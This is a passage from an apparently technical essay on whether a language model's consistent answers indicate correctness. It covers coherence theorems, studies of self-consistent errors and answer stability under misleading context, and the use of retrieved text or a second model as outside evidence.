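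Olsson's theorem of 2005 needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. It fixes how likely each witness is to be reliable and lets the prior probability of the claim vary. In one example, each witness either knows the truth or guesses, and a guessing witness affirms the claim with a probability equal to its prior. If each has a 10 per cent chance of knowing, their agreement raises a claim with a prior of 0.1 to 0.33 and one with a prior of 0.5 to 0.60. If each has a 50 per cent chance of knowing, the probabilities rise to 0.93 and 0.90, so the claim with the lower prior ends up more probable. Shogenji's measure of coherence always gives the higher score to agreement on the claim with the lower prior. Any measure that scores the two cases differently will, at some level of reliability, give the higher score to the claim that ends up less probable.

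Some philosophers accept these results but defend a weaker role for mutual support. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. Olsson argues that incoherence is still often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. Others question the theorems' assumptions, especially about what is held fixed. But the more a defender holds fixed, the closer the connection between coherence and probability comes to being true by definition. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann rank one set above another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability. Their method would leave the lopsided and mixed sets unranked.

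These theorems compare whole sets of beliefs, so they do not show that a solver will correct a particular claim badly. But they are a reason not to trust a model more on one subject than on another just because its answers there are more consistent. That judgment requires some knowledge of how reliable the model's answers are on each subject.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model repeats a mistake. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, questions about science and general knowledge. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers and used a relation model to check whether all of them meant the same thing. If so, they counted the answer as a self-consistent error.

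Larger models made far fewer errors where the samples differed, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the samples agreed, stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, repeated sampling will therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. The study tested models from 2024 and doesn't show whether the pattern continues in the much stronger models of 2026.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both question sets.

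| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in meaning among samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The failure in the first row follows largely from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The other rows are more informative. They show that a model has nearly the same signs of confidence in its repeated errors as in its right answers, and that even a probe trained with labels separates them less well. This is a problem for every method that starts from the model's confidence, because a repeated error enters the belief graph with a large weight.

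A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The improvement in the last row could come from this difference or from greater knowledge, since the second model was often larger. Comparing two small models helps to separate these causes. Probes on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B were equally good at judging Qwen2.5 7B's answers on science, with an AUROC of 0.81 each. Adding the Qwen 3B probe to the original probe raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836, while adding the Llama probe raised it to 0.845. The gap is small, but we would expect it if models from different families share fewer errors.

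Models seem to share some errors. *Is This Your Final Answer?* averages the results of 16 models on each question and finds a group of questions with low accuracy but stable answers, especially in high-school statistics. It suggests that these questions trigger common misconceptions. But the averages don't show that the models chose the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues' figure covers only one pair of models. It is unclear whether errors shared by several models become rarer with scale, and models that learn from much the same text might well keep them.

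### Where stable answers are better answers

*Is This Your Final Answer?* also provides evidence in favour of consistency. Its method, cross-contextual consistency (C3), begins a question with a sentence that is on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, it asks which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 after stating that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The program samples 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with such sentences, and gives a high score if the two sets of answers have similar distributions. The table compares the AUROC of this score, averaged over 16 models, with that of agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question.

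| Test | Repeated question | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| Word problems in arithmetic | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Code | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.823 |

C3 did better on all six tests, by between 0.015 and 0.079. On SimpleQA, where the models were mostly wrong, it also cut the calibration error from 0.393 to 0.166. The added sentence seems to make the model give up answers it holds weakly. It would not correct a firm misconception, and C3 helped least on high-school statistics, where the paper found many stable wrong answers.

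*Illusions of Confidence?* tests whether a model's answers about a fact agree with its answers about neighbouring facts. It uses 2,000 facts about science, culture, society and sport, each with about eight neighbours. The score for each fact is the proportion of correct answers to the main question, multiplied by the geometric mean of the proportions for the neighbouring questions. A model that always gets the main question right, and gets two neighbouring questions right 90 and 40 per cent of the time, scores 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

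They then took only the questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and tested the model on them again with misleading text. In one test, other agents in the conversation gave a wrong answer or discussed a misleading alternative. In another, the misleading text came from sources of varying authority. The table shows the percentage fall in accuracy for the 35 per cent of facts with the lowest neighbour scores and the 35 per cent with the highest.

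| Model | Other agents: low score | Other agents: high score | Misleading sources: low score | Misleading sources: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Answers with well-known neighbours were thus more stable, although the model had seemed equally certain of all the answers when it was asked each question on its own. The difference in stability between the two groups showed no clear trend with size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

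The result does not show that stable answers are true, because every answer in the test was right to begin with and the researchers scored the neighbours against known answers. A false belief with false neighbours might resist pressure just as well. The same paper describes a way to train a model for stability, by teaching it to give the same answer whatever text comes before the question. On 100 newly taught facts, average accuracy under pressure was 60.6 per cent with this method, compared with 33.4 per cent for the best alternative. The method does not depend on the facts being true, and the researchers warn that it could entrench incorrect information. After such training, a stable answer would be weaker evidence that the model is right.

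### What separates the cases

These findings are compatible if we consider the source of an error. When a model doesn't know an answer, it may guess. There are usually many possible wrong answers, so its guesses vary between samples and contexts, as Lewis expected of false witnesses. C3 and repeated sampling both exploit this variation. Open-ended questions about a name or date work better for this than yes/no questions, because two wrong answers to the same yes/no question must agree.

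When a model has learned a mistake, it gives the same wrong answer each time, so repeating the question won't expose the error. Related claims still can, if the model learned them from other material. Macaw, for example, denied that a sparrow has feet but correctly classed it as a bird. If the related answers come from the same false account, they will support the mistake. Neither study shows how many repeated errors are of each kind, because Tan and colleagues did not ask about related claims, and the study of neighbouring facts left out the questions that the model got wrong.

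### Evidence with different errors

Philosophers have long objected that a coherent system of beliefs may have no connection with the world, and that other, incompatible systems may be just as coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most leading defenders of coherence respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In Paul Thagard's theory, for instance, observation reports have some acceptability of their own. A correction program can give a similar role to evidence from outside the model.

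Retrieved text is one source of outside evidence, and FactReasoner already uses it. How much it helps depends on its weight. The model in the earlier example believes that a bat is a bird (0.8) and does not suckle its young (0.9). Suppose a passage with a reliability of 0.99 states that bats do suckle their young. If the solver uses these numbers as weights, the penalty is 0.99 for rejecting the passage and 1.7 for accepting it, because accepting it means changing both beliefs. The solver therefore rejects the passage and keeps both errors. If the weights are the logarithms of the odds, as in ConCoRD, the penalty is 4.6 for rejecting the passage and 3.6 for accepting it, so the solver corrects both beliefs. Retrieved text is not fully independent either, because the model may have learned its mistake from the same websites.

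A second model can provide evidence that an answer is right even when more samples from the first model cannot. Suppose the second model repeats 10 per cent of the first model's fixed errors, roughly as Tan and colleagues found, and gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time when the first model is right. A match between the two models then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 8. Another sample from the first model would match whether the answer was right or wrong, so it would barely change the odds.

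Observed outcomes do not depend on what any model has learned about the past, so an election result can refute a whole set of coherent forecasts. Yuan and colleagues used past outcomes to train the model that revised GPT-5.1's forecasts. But outcomes often arrive too late to correct the forecast in question, and many claims have no outcome to observe.

Researchers can also use outcomes and other known answers to measure how far errors coincide, by counting how often a neighbour supports the target when the target is false. Suppose neighbours support true targets 90 per cent of the time. If they support false targets only 10 per cent of the time, one supporting neighbour should multiply the target's odds of being true by 9. If they support false targets 60 per cent of the time, it should multiply those odds by only 1.5.
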